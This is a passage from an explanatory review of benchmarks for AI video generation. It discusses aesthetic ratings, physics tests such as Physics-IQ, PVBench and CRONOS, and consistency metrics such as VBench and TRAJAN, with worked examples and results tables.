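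This measures control more than beauty. A model that lights every café beautifully but doesn't produce firelight when asked scores poorly. That low score is fair if the user is a cinematographer, but someone who types one line and accepts the result would care much less. *CineTechBench* tests the narrower skill of reproducing film camera movements from a prompt or from key frames.

The models in *Stable Cinemetrics* date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble with film craft. *FilmBench* was published in July 2026 with directors and teachers from the Beijing Film Academy. Its 1,169 prompts come from clips of award-winning films, and 1,056 ask for several shots. Leading models scored much lower on it than they usually do on earlier benchmarks. They were consistently weak in "dynamic aesthetics" and did worse on several shots than on one, and the weaker models dropped the most.

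### Do looks still separate the leading models?

Aesthetic scores may still help people choose between video models, despite the common view that the best ones now all look good. Inbasekar and colleagues say that models have largely converged on aesthetics, but the lighting scores they report range from 3.47 to 4.14 out of 5, compared with 4.59 to 4.86 for colour.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own video model, gives the most detailed figures against the claim. ByteDance had outside experts, including people from advertising and game production, rate clips from six commercial models without knowing which model had made each clip.

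| Model | Mean aesthetics score (1–5) | Clips rated 3 or higher | Clips rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.67 | 96.3% | 61.7% |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.36 | 91.1% | 43.6% |
| Kling 2.6 | 3.21 | 90.8% | 29.8% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 3.19 | 96.9% | 21.8% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.88 | 74.4% | 13.8% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.82 | 63.2% | 20.0% |

ByteDance's first-place result deserves suspicion because the company designed the test and also used evaluators' reactions to tune the model's look. It had less reason to favour one rival over another, so Kling 3.0's lead of more than half a point over Sora 2 Pro may be more reliable.

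The last two columns show how the claim can seem true. Four of the six models pass more than 90% of the time when the question is whether a clip looks acceptable, so that test is close to saturated. Asking whether the clip looks good separates the same four models, with pass rates from 22% to 62%. An evaluator who finds that all models look alike may have used too low a standard.

Aesthetic quality is probably less useful than motion for telling current models apart, but it still helps. The scores of the six models span 0.85 points on aesthetics, 1.04 on prompt following and 1.36 on motion. Without Seedance 2.0, however, aesthetics separates the other five more than prompt following does (0.54 points against 0.42).

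A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with. Sora 2 leads in *VGA-Bench*, where most of the other models are older and open, but Sora 2 Pro ranks last of the six in ByteDance's test.

### Professional taste and lay taste

ByteDance used professional raters, while the 40 people in the *VGA-Bench* survey were lay viewers. It is unclear whether the two groups would pick the same clips. The survey can't show this because it compares its viewers with a network, and a poor match could come from the network's errors as easily as from a difference in taste.

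A cleaner design would have both groups rate the same clips, as *Sci-VBench* (2026) did for science videos. Experts in each subject rated the clips, and so did two groups of non-experts, one with only the prompt and the other with a reference guide and a scoring rubric. Non-experts who had the rubric agreed with the experts more closely than any VLM judge in the test did. This result may not extend to aesthetic quality, because a rubric can list the facts a science video has to get right but not what makes a café beautiful.

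Professionals don't always agree with each other about aesthetic quality. In *StudioBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that produce films, nine trained raters agreed well on the sound but much less on the picture. In *Beyond Coherence* (2026), a benchmark of editing techniques, raters agreed more than 70% of the time on every dimension. They all had at least three years' experience in editing or similar work, but had also studied written instructions meant to keep personal preference out of their answers. Shared instructions make ratings more consistent partly by having raters apply a rule instead of their own taste, so high agreement doesn't show that professionals like the same things.

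Profession also explains less than one might expect about how strongly raters prefer one clip to another. In the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, raters could call a clip slightly, clearly or much better than the other. The four video experts varied widely, choosing "much better" between 16% and 57% of the time, so the gap between the rater from visual art (63%) and the mathematician (5%) may not be due to training.

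Cultural differences in taste are even harder to test, because most people who rate clips come from a few places. The documentation for one of the LAION predictor's training sets says that its raters were largely Western, educated and fond of fantasy art. Chatterjee and colleagues note that film-making terms and their connotations vary between regions, and that their own list of controls reflects the experts they knew.

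The purpose of a clip can change how good people judge it to be, even when they share the same taste. Social-media adverts of the kind Law and colleagues studied use shorter shots than films do, along with techniques that are rarer in films, so someone applying a film editor's standard may mark them down for choices that suit an advert. These adverts must also get the brand right, so an Adidas advert with a Nike logo in one shot is useless even if it looks good.

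## How can one tell whether a video obeys physics?

A clip can be beautiful and still show coffee running through the bottom of the cup. Evaluators can detect such errors in three ways: by asking people whether the clip looks right, by filming the same event and comparing the two, or by measuring how things in the clip move and checking the measurements against physical laws.

These tests can disagree about the same clip. Suppose a model animates a picture of a cup at the edge of a table, and the cup falls and lands on its handle. Viewers may find this natural. If the cup landed on its rim in the real footage, comparing the two would count the clip as partly wrong. Measurement might show that the cup took twice as long to fall as it should under gravity, which viewers would probably take for slow motion.

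### Asking people

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests video models with prompts that describe actions. Bansal and colleagues took more than 600 actions from existing video collections and dropped those that involve little physics, such as typing or petting a cat. That left 197, made up of 143 sports and other physical activities and 54 things people do to objects. A language model then wrote 20 prompts for each action, 3,940 in all. One prompt describes an archer who draws the bow, releases the arrow and hits the bullseye. Bansal and colleagues used 590 of the prompts for testing and the rest to train an automatic scorer.

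Three people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on two questions: whether it showed what the prompt described, and whether it followed physical common sense. Raters did not see the prompt while they judged the physics, so they could not lower that rating because the clip left out something the prompt asked for. The main result is the joint score, the share of clips whose average rating, after rounding, is at least 4 on both questions.

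The physics rating has to be combined with the prompt rating, because a model could do well on physics alone by generating clips in which nothing happens, such as an archer standing still. Rating the physics of only those clips that match their prompts doesn't work either. A model that followed one prompt in a thousand, and got the physics right in that one clip, would score 100%. However, one can't tell from a low joint score whether the model failed to follow the prompts or got the physics wrong.

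Bansal and colleagues tested seven models. Wan 2.1 had the highest joint score, 32.6%, and VideoCrafter2 the lowest, 10.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 23.3%, but the researchers had to generate its clips by hand and made only 60, so its true score could easily be 11 points higher or lower. On a harder set of 60 actions, Wan 2.1 fell to 21.9% and CogVideoX to zero, but the zero is uninformative because the researchers had picked actions that CogVideoX failed.

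Raters agreed with one another 75% to 80% of the time. They also checked clips against specific rules, for example that a juggler must end up with as many balls as he started with. Clips broke about 40% of the rules that depend on conservation of mass or momentum, but under 20% of those about reflection or buoyancy. The ratings for the whole test cost $2,600, which is cheap for human evaluation. Raters can see that a ball falls oddly, but they can't tell by eye that it accelerates at 7 metres per second squared.

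### Comparing with real footage

Physics-IQ, described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026; first released in January 2025), does not rely on opinion. The researchers ran 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each one twice and filmed it from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second clips. A model receives a text description and the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds if it accepts images but not video, and must generate the next five seconds.

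The cameras never moved, so software can find the action by marking the pixels that change from one frame to the next. Four measures compare the marks in the generated clip with those in the real one:

- Where things move. The software marks every pixel where something moved at any time, then divides the area that the two clips share by the area they cover together. If each clip has 100 marked pixels and 50 are the same, the result is 50 / 150, or 0.33.
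- Where and when they move, which is the same calculation done frame by frame.
- Where and how much they move. This separates a pendulum, which keeps crossing the same spot, from a ball that rolls past once.
- How the action looks, measured as the average squared difference between matching pixels.

Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly, scoring only 0.678 against each other on the first measure. Motamed and colleagues therefore divide a model's result on each of the first three measures by the result for the two real takes, average the three ratios, and subtract a penalty for pixel error. A clip gets 100 if it differs from the footage only as much as a second real take does.

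In the original study, VideoPoet had the highest Physics-IQ score of eight model versions, at 29.5, and Sora had the lowest, at 10.0. People's choices matched these scores only roughly. When participants picked the more plausible of a real and a generated clip, they chose the generated one in at most 2 of 25 trials for any model. When they compared two models, they preferred the one with the higher score in 67 of 100 trials. The higher-scoring model won 22 of 25 trials in one pair, but only 10 of 25 in a pair whose scores were 1.3 points apart. A small gap in Physics-IQ scores is therefore weak evidence that people would see any difference.

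These scores are now out of date. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest score on the original test at 62.6. Rädsch and colleagues also audited the test with two of its creators. Of the 198 test cases, 69 had unclear or false prompts, and 59 had reference footage with movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the prompts, masked the stray movement and scored each clip separately so that all clips count equally. They then ran six models on both versions of the test, starting each video from a single picture.

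| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The leader dropped to third and the last-placed model more than doubled its score. The new scoring formula did not change the order, so the changes came from the prompts and the cleaned footage. Sora 2 had been moving the camera, which makes every pixel change and ruins all four measures. The old prompts included the phrase "no camera movement", and many models handle negations badly. The new prompts describe a fixed camera filming in real time. Much of what the original test recorded as bad physics was therefore a failure to follow the camera instruction.

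The audit also found that Sora 2, a commercial model, scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025 but 12.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeat runs in April differed by only about a point, so chance can't explain the drop. OpenAI probably changed something behind the interface.

Results from October 2026 are still below half the maximum score. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports the corrected score for open models that the score's developers had trained further to improve their physics. Starting from a picture, these models scored between 29.2 and 43.6. One of them scored 36.0 from a picture and 45.1 from video, as expected, since a still frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. Giving the same model a more detailed prompt with the picture raised its score nearly as much, to 43.6.

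The test's most basic weakness, which Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge and the audit could not fix, is that it treats one filmed outcome as the correct one. A generated cup that lands on its handle loses marks if the real cup landed on its rim, although both are possible. The test also doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

### A ball dropped from 1.25 metres

Measurement needs no footage, because the law itself supplies the right answer. Take a prompt for a ball that rolls off a table and drops 1.25 metres. Ignoring air resistance, an object that starts from rest falls a distance h = ½gt² in time t, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The ball should therefore land after

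t = √(2h / g) = √(2.5 / 9.8) ≈ 0.505 seconds,

which is about 12 frames at 24 frames per second.

To test a clip, software outlines the ball in each frame and records the position of its centre. Suppose the 1.25 metres take up 500 pixels, so that a metre is 400 pixels. A ball that obeys gravity then moves like this:

| Frame | Time (s) | Distance fallen (m) | Distance in pixels | Pixels since last row |
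|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.31 | 123 | 92 |
| 9 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 276 | 153 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 1.23 | 490 | 214 |

Each number in the last column is about 61 larger than the one above it. Dividing 61 pixels by the square of the 0.125-second interval gives an acceleration of about 3,900 pixels per second squared. At 400 pixels per metre, that is about 9.8 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball sank at a steady speed, all four numbers in the last column would be the same and the acceleration would be zero.

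A generated clip shows no real objects that someone could measure, so software has to estimate the scale from the familiar objects in it. If the estimate makes everything 25% larger than the prompt intended, the measured acceleration of a falling object also rises by 25%, from 9.8 to about 12.3 m/s².

Slow motion distorts the measurement more, because the formula squares time. If the clip plays at half speed, the fall takes 1.01 seconds and the measured acceleration drops to a quarter, or 2.45 m/s². That may be a gross physics error or just slow-motion footage, which is a common way to film a fall. A viewer can't tell which from the pixels alone, because a ball that falls 5 metres in real time also takes 1.01 seconds. A small scene in slow motion can look identical to a scene four times as large at normal speed.

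The frame rate adds a smaller error. Miscounting the frames until the ball lands by one gives 11.9 or 8.5 m/s² instead of 9.8. Fitting a curve through all the ball's positions is better, although by the end the ball moves about 20 centimetres per frame and may be blurred.

Part of the test still works despite these problems. The gaps in the last column, 31, 92, 153 and 214, are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Any object falling freely from rest gives that ratio over equal intervals, at any scale and any constant playback speed. The test can therefore rule out a clip in which the ball doesn't speed up in this pattern. If a clip passes, the ball accelerates as falling objects do, but possibly at the wrong rate.

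### Measuring everything at once

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, automates this kind of check. It has 600 scenes, each in a text-only version and a version with a starting picture. Six models generated a ten-second clip from each version, about 7,200 in total. Of the 46 dimensions scored, 21 concern the prompt, common sense and the look of the clip. The other 25 are physical, and 17 of these are scored entirely by measurement. A vision-language model alone judges four that are hard to measure, such as whether ice melts properly, and the remaining four combine both methods.

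For a falling object, one program outlines it, another tracks it, and a third estimates the scale in metres. Chen and colleagues assume that 24 frames are one second, so slow motion can count against a clip when they compare a speed or acceleration with its expected value. Some of their checks on forces don't depend on scale, and neither does the 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 ratio. For collisions, the prompt states the objects' relative masses, so they can compare momentum before and after. Fixed thresholds then convert each measurement into a score from 1 to 5. The thresholds can be generous, since a clip can earn a 5 with total momentum off by almost 30%.

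The table shows the results for clips made from text alone, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out the scores for behaviour and common sense.

| Model | Following the prompt | Picture and smoothness | Geometry | Materials, heat and light | Motion | Forces and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
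| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that video models do much worse on physics than on everything else. That is plausible, but the table isn't enough to show it, because they set the thresholds by hand. The gap between a score of 30 for forces and 92 for following the prompt would shrink if they had allowed larger errors in forces or only smaller ones in following the prompt. Comparing models within a column is safer. Seedance 2.5 leads in five of the six columns, and its lead is widest in materials, heat and light.

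Adding a starting picture improved prompt-following for all six models. On forces and conservation, three models improved and the other three got worse, so a picture of the scene evidently isn't enough for a model to predict what happens next.

Ten trained raters judged clips from three of the models, 15 for each physical dimension. The overall rank correlation between their judgments and the scores was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a vision-language model scored the same dimensions in place of the measurements, the correlation was only 0.14.

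Agreement varied widely between dimensions, which the average does not show. It was 0.83 for conservation of energy, 0.64 for momentum, 0.59 for the effects of forces and only 0.13 for object permanence. With only 15 clips, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and five of the 25 dimensions are below that.

Some dimensions also give nearly the same score to every model. Across all twelve combinations of model and input, average scores out of 5 range from 2.90 to 3.10 for speed and acceleration, and from 1.00 to 1.19 for rotation. Either all six models are equally bad on these dimensions, or the software returns about the same value for any clip. The falling-ball example makes the second explanation plausible, since both dimensions compare a measured speed with an expected one.

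Tracking is also less suited to splashes and spreading liquids, which have no single path to follow. Rädsch and colleagues point out that *Morpheus*, an earlier benchmark that checks whether moving objects conserve quantities such as energy, has to leave them out. Tracking would work well for the waiter's falling spoon but not for his coffee.

### Changing what should not matter

A ball's color and the camera's position don't affect how the ball rolls off a table. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) test whether video models' predictions reflect this. They call the property counterfactual physical consistency, meaning that a model's predictions stay coherent when one thing in the starting picture changes.

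The 2,025 reference clips, rendered in a game engine, each show one of three events: an object rolls off an edge and falls, an object hits another, or an object passes behind another and reappears. Camera position, setting, object and colour vary one at a time. Changing the colour or camera position doesn't affect the physics, but a heavier object or a higher table changes what should happen.

The design also addresses the main objection to Physics-IQ. A picture of a ball doesn't show how bouncy it is, so the researchers rendered each scene three times with different physical settings, such as high, medium and low elasticity. They compare a generated clip with the version it matches best.

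A clip succeeds only if it passes five checks and nothing vanishes. Four checks measure how steady the background is, how closely the movement matches the reference, and whether each object keeps its appearance and its shape. For the fifth, a vision-language model answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball accelerates as it falls. Of the eight open models tested, MiniMax H3 did best, with 36% of its clips passing. For Cosmos 3 Super, 30% of clips passed when it was given five frames of video and 19% when it was given one picture. No other model got above 23%, and the worst got 1%.

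Three annotators each rated 540 of the clips. All the measures correlated positively with their ratings, which the researchers also used to set the pass marks. The newest models came out too late to be included in this study. Of the models included, only Wan 2.2 averaged above 2 out of 5 for how well the event itself unfolded.

To measure consistency, Begiristain and colleagues compute the difference in score between clips that differ in only one factor, then divide it by the difference that a new seed alone makes. A result above 1 means that changing the factor, for example by moving the camera, affects the clip's quality more than a new seed does. Colour mattered least, although for two of the weaker models a new colour changed the quality at least as much as a new seed. Moving the camera mattered a lot for every model, even though nothing in the scene had changed.

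This number compares the quality of the clips, not their outcomes. A model could look consistent even if its red ball dropped straight down and its blue ball flew off in an arc, as long as both clips scored equally well. A model that did badly on every clip would also look consistent, but in practice the models that succeeded more often were also more consistent.

*CRONOS* covers only rigid objects and leaves out closed commercial models because outsiders can't reproduce results for them. A small trial with real footage gave similar results. Anyone comparing models can still easily borrow the idea by requesting the same event from two angles and checking whether it obeys physics in both.

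### Does a realistic clip show that a model understands physics?

Motamed and colleagues describe both sides of this dispute. Optimists argue that a model can't predict the next frame of a video unless it has learned that things fall and that juice changes the colour of water. Language models learn a great deal from predicting the next word, and video models might do the same with frames. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on video can't push an object to see what happens, so it can't easily tell causes from coincidences. They argue that a model can make a video look real by reproducing common patterns from its training data.

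Motamed and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the models they tested. Their abstract describes physical understanding as "unrelated to visual realism". To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 77.3% of the time for VideoPoet. Yet VideoPoet had the best physics score and Sora the worst. Across the eight model versions, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which is not statistically significant.

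This evidence is thin. With eight data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real link. The result also depends on Sora. Without it, the correlation for the other seven is about +0.2. Sora lost many of its points for cutting to new shots rather than for making things fall the wrong way. Sora's clips fooled Gemini, but in 25 trials people never found one more plausible than the real clip. Gemini's poor performance may be due more to its own weakness as a judge than to Sora's realism.

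Later studies give better evidence that a video's visual quality is a poor guide to its physics. Across thousands of individual clips, Bansal and colleagues compared physics ratings with automatic scores for aesthetic quality and amount of motion. The correlations were 0.09 and close to zero, respectively, and a strong link would have shown up in a sample that large. The weak point is the aesthetic score, which reflects the biases of LAION's predictor. In *PVBench*, Wan 2.2 ranked second of six models for picture and smoothness but last for physics overall, while MiniMax H3 ranked last for picture and second for physics. *CRONOS* found that Wan 2.2 had the steadiest backgrounds of any model in the clips of falling objects, but fell short of the pass mark for physical plausibility.

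Some objections are about what the tests measure. The rewritten prompts doubled Sora 2's score without any change to the model, so a low score doesn't always mean a poor grasp of physics. Other objections point to partial success. Motamed and colleagues themselves note that VideoPoet smeared paint on glass correctly. When Runway's model had to show a burning match going into water, it made a lit candle appear from nowhere. Although this is physically impossible, they take it as a hint of partial understanding because candles are associated with matches.

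Both sides cite the same study of simple simulated worlds, by Kang and colleagues. Motamed and colleagues take it as a sign that video models can learn physical laws if they see enough data. Begiristain and colleagues cite it for the finding that larger models don't necessarily learn laws that hold in unfamiliar situations. Their own results fit that finding, though they compared sizes within only one model family. The version of Cosmos 2.5 with 14 billion parameters succeeded less often than the one with 2 billion (14% against 23% with video input).

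Much of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". These tests all score the clips a model produces, not what happens inside it. A high score wouldn't prove that a model understands physics, because developers now optimise for Physics-IQ directly, and a 2025 conference ran a public contest on it. But to compare video models, it is enough to know that a clip can look real and still get the physics wrong, and there is good evidence for that. A rating for realism or beauty therefore can't replace a physics test.

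## How is consistency over time measured?

A tablecloth that turns from white to cream halfway through a clip breaks no law of motion, so most physics tests would miss it. Consistency scores look for such changes. In the café clip, at least five things can go wrong:

- Flicker: the weave of the tablecloth shimmers although nothing in the picture moves.
- Jitter: the waiter's tray crosses the room in small jumps.
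- Drift: his face or waistcoat changes little by little until he is someone else.
- Lost objects: the sugar bowl disappears behind his arm and comes out as a milk jug, or doesn't come out at all.
- Rearranged rooms: the camera turns away from the window and back, and the window has moved.

No single calculation detects both short-term and long-term inconsistencies well. Flicker and jitter show up between neighbouring frames, but a change in a window's position shows up only when software compares frames several seconds apart.

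### Subject consistency

VBench compares every frame with the first frame of the clip and with the one just before it. It treats each frame's DINO features as a list of numbers and scales each list to length 1. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products then gives their similarity, which is 1 for identical frames. For a clip of T frames with features d₁, d₂ and so on, the score is

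S = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ½ (d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ), summed over t = 2 to T.

Take a clip with only four frames:

| Frame | Similarity to the first frame | Similarity to the previous frame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.93) / 3 ≈ 0.957. Each frame closely resembles the one before it, but the similarity to the first frame falls steadily, as it would if the waiter were slowly turning into another man. Without the comparison to the first frame, drift would barely affect the score.

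When each frame after the first is scored by its average similarity to the first frame and the previous frame, a brief failure barely lowers the clip's score. Suppose a person's face collapses in one frame of an otherwise perfect 121-frame clip, and that frame has a similarity of 0.5 to all the others. It gets 0.5, the next frame gets 0.75, and the other 118 get 1, so the clip still scores 0.994, although a viewer would probably see the glitch. Such averaging may help explain why six models scored within about three points of one another when Inbasekar and colleagues ran VBench.

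VBench uses DINO because it was not trained to ignore differences between members of the same class, such as two waiters. For background consistency, VBench uses the same formula with CLIP features.

Despite its name, the subject score uses the whole frame. If the prompt calls for the camera to circle the table, a clip that does this loses points because new stretches of wall keep appearing behind the waiter. *What Are You Doing?* (2025), a benchmark for generated videos of people, isolates the person in each frame before comparing frames. This made the score about 5% more accurate and brought it closer to human judgments of whether the person stayed the same.

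### Why a frozen clip gets full marks

A clip that repeats its first frame to the end scores 1, because every similarity between its frames is 1. *TSD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, tests this on clips from a large model. Freezing each clip at its first frame raised all four VBench scores that reward similarity between frames and left the scores for aesthetic and imaging quality nearly unchanged.

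For this reason, VBench also scores dynamic degree, the share of a model's clips that count as moving. Software estimates how far each part of the picture moves between consecutive frames and averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts. A clip counts as moving if this average is high enough.

The four models in the original VBench test show why the scores belong together:

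| Model | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 42.2% | 92.2% | 96.5% |
| LaVie | 49.7% | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| ModelScope | 66.4% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| VideoCrafter | 89.7% | 86.2% | 91.8% |

Among four models, the more a model's clips move, the less consistent and smooth they are, without exception. The models could differ in many other ways, but *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern within single models. A technique that increased motion in three models also lowered subject consistency in two of them, Wan 2.1 1.3B and LTX. Some of that drop may be real damage and some may be unavoidable, because a man who turns round looks different from behind, but the score can't separate the two.

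Dynamic degree is also flawed because it rewards any change at all. When *TSD* shuffled the frames of its clips, which destroys all sensible movement, dynamic degree rose from 0.69 to 0.97. *Steady-Forcing* (2026) describes a subtler case in long nature videos that should look as if a fixed camera had filmed them. The method that scored highest on motion had the least stable background because its whole scene was sliding, yet it could still come first on the VBench average. This argument favors the paper's own method, which scored last or second to last on motion, but the explanation is plausible.

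Human ratings can have the opposite bias. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the ratings published with EvalCrafter, an older benchmark, and found that people mostly gave lower marks to clips with a lot of motion, however realistic it looked. The paper corrects for this by comparing scores only within groups of clips that have similar amounts of motion. An evaluator can do the same with VBench, since consistency scores are most informative when the models' clips move about equally. Including a motion score in an overall average doesn't solve the problem, because a model can make up for low motion with high consistency, or the reverse.

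### Flicker and smoothness

In a moving scene, most pixels change for good reasons. VBench therefore measures flicker only on clips in which nothing should move. Its prompts describe still scenes, and software discards any clip that moves anyway, which is why a full run needs 25 clips per flicker prompt when most dimensions need five. For the remaining clips, the software averages the change in each pixel from one frame to the next, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and converts this average change D into a score:

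flicker score = (255 − D) / 255

If the average pixel changes by 5 levels, the score is 250 / 255, or 98%. A higher score means less flicker. The four models in the original test scored between 97.6% and 98.3%, a difference of less than two brightness levels.

A model could be steady in still scenes but flicker when things move. VBench tested this by having people compare flicker in three sets of clips with little, some and much motion. The models' results correlated at about 99% between any two sets. This is reassuring but again rests on only four models.

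The motion smoothness metric detects jitter. Software removes every second frame, and a frame-interpolation network trained to fill gaps in real video reconstructs the missing ones. If a waiter's tray is 100 pixels from the left edge in one frame and 108 in the frame after next, the network will place it at about 104 in the missing frame. If the generated frame had it at 109, the two frames differ and the score falls. This works because objects rarely change course within a few hundredths of a second. A cup hitting the floor does, however, so a correct clip of one may also lose points.

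Another measure, warping error, can handle moving scenes. Software estimates where each pixel of one frame goes in the next, moves it there, and subtracts the result from the actual next frame, leaving out areas that something has covered. The difference shows change that movement doesn't explain, such as a shimmering tablecloth under a moving hand. Like flicker and smoothness, warping error covers only frames that are adjacent or very close together, so it can't detect that a sugar bowl disappears and returns as a jug a second later.

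### Following points through the clip

Point tracking covers longer stretches. A tracker picks a spot, such as a button on the waiter's waistcoat, and records its position in every frame and whether something hides it. Allen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a score called TRAJAN on such tracks:

1. A tracker follows many points through the clip.
2. A network trained on real video compresses the tracks into a code of fixed size.
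3. From this code and the starting position of a point outside the original set, the network predicts that point's path.
4. Software compares the predicted path with the tracked one.

The network learned from real motion, so it should predict unnatural motion badly. Its predictions are scored as C / (C + W + M), where C is the number of correct predictions, W is the number of wrong predictions and M is the number of real positions the network missed. If 80 of 100 visible points land close enough to their true positions, the other 20 count both as wrong predictions and as misses, so the ratio is 80 / 120, or 0.67. The final score averages this ratio over several definitions of "close enough".

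To test the score, Allen and colleagues collected human ratings of generated clips from two older benchmarks, EvalCrafter and VideoPhy. Three people from a pool of ten rated each clip. The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and these ratings, first for EvalCrafter and then for VideoPhy. I3D is the action-recognition network that FVD uses.

| Score | Consistency of motion | Consistency of appearance | Realism | Interactions |
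|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJAN | 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| Warping error | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.03 |
| I3D | −0.01 / 0.09 | −0.03 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.09 |

TRAJAN has the best results, but its lead over the much simpler warping error is tiny on EvalCrafter, and a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to choose the better of two clips. The correlation is low partly because the raters disagreed with each other. Their ratings of the same clip differed about half as much as one person's ratings varied across the whole collection, so no score could match them perfectly.

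Averaging over many clips removes much of this noise. TRAJAN's ranking of the 11 models in EvalCrafter had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking for realism, compared with 0.07 for VideoMAE, the network that Ge and colleagues used to repair FVD. TRAJAN can also show where a clip goes wrong. In one example, a glove changes shape in the opening frames, and the badly predicted points cluster on the glove at that moment.

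Lost objects are still hard to detect automatically. In one clip, a beer glass sinks into the table and vanishes. People rated the clip poorly, but it scored well on every automatic metric in the study because the glass moved smoothly and the tracker could follow it. Detecting this failure requires knowing that a glass can't sink into a table, which a record of movement doesn't show.

### Rebuilding the room

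Several newer scores test whether a single three-dimensional model of a scene fits every frame, as it should for things that don't move, such as the walls of a café. *MultiWorld* (2026), a paper on generating one scene from several viewpoints, uses the program DROID-SLAM to estimate the camera's position in each frame and the distance to everything visible. The software can then calculate where a spot seen in one frame should appear in another. If the corner of a picture on the wall should be at pixel (400, 220) but appears at (403, 224), the error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. The reprojection error is the average over all matched spots, and lower is better.

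There are several variants:

- *Do View-Consistent Representations Matter for Camera-Controlled Video Generation?* (2025) uses reprojection error together with MEt3R, which measures the mismatch in image features instead of pixels.
- *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate scenes for robots, also compares colours between viewpoints, which catches flickering textures that geometry misses. It counts how many elements of a 3D model the software can recover as well, since this number falls when frames contradict one another.
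- *VideoGPA* (2026) includes a comparison between the original frames and pictures rendered from the reconstructed scene.

*World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026) gives a reason to be careful when comparing rendered pictures with the original frames. If the frames contradict one another, the comparison only measures how well the reconstruction copied the contradictions.

Reprojection is the most direct way to detect a window that changes position while the camera is turned away, provided that the software matches frames from before and after the turn. It only works if the camera moves, and *GeoVideo* (2025) found that clips from the model CogVideoX showed too little change of viewpoint for software to reconstruct the scene. *VideoGPA* handled frozen clips manually, by removing static videos before scoring. Moving people also cause problems. If a waiter walks through a room,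 for example, his movement counts as an error unless the software excludes him.

It is less clear how well 3D scores match what viewers notice. A window that shifts by a hand's width produces a large error that many people would overlook, while a noticeable change to a person's nose hardly affects the score. *VideoGPA* used a separate model, VideoReward, to estimate human preferences.

### Longer videos and several shots

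A cut distorts most of these scores because the picture changes completely from one frame to the next, so similarity drops and the software registers a burst of motion. An advert with ten good cuts would score as very inconsistent. Benchmarks for longer videos therefore locate the cuts first, or compare the characters instead of whole frames.

In *LoCoT2V-Bench*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems with 234 prompts based on real YouTube videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The prompts average about 250 words and describe several scenes. Software finds each character from a short description, such as "woman in white", and a vision-language model discards wrong matches. The character consistency score is the average similarity between the clearest view of the character and all other views of that character. Background consistency is the similarity between neighbouring frames.

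Sixteen of the 17 systems scored above 95% for background, but only LongLive scored above 50% for characters, at 54.9%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a character's identity is much harder for models to preserve than a setting. They may be right, but the two scores aren't comparable. The background score compares neighbouring frames, which are nearly identical in any video, so a room could change completely over 30 seconds and still score high. The character score compares views that can be half a minute apart. The lowest character score, 5.6%, is also too low to come from drift alone, and probably includes videos in which the software never found the right character.

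Three annotators rated 5% of the videos. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.50 for character consistency and 0.51 for background consistency, compared with 0.33 and 0.35 for the corresponding scores in VBench-Long. Zheng and colleagues also tried removing the characters from each frame before comparing backgrounds, but the correlation fell to 0.31. Networks like CLIP learn from complete pictures and may handle pictures with holes badly.

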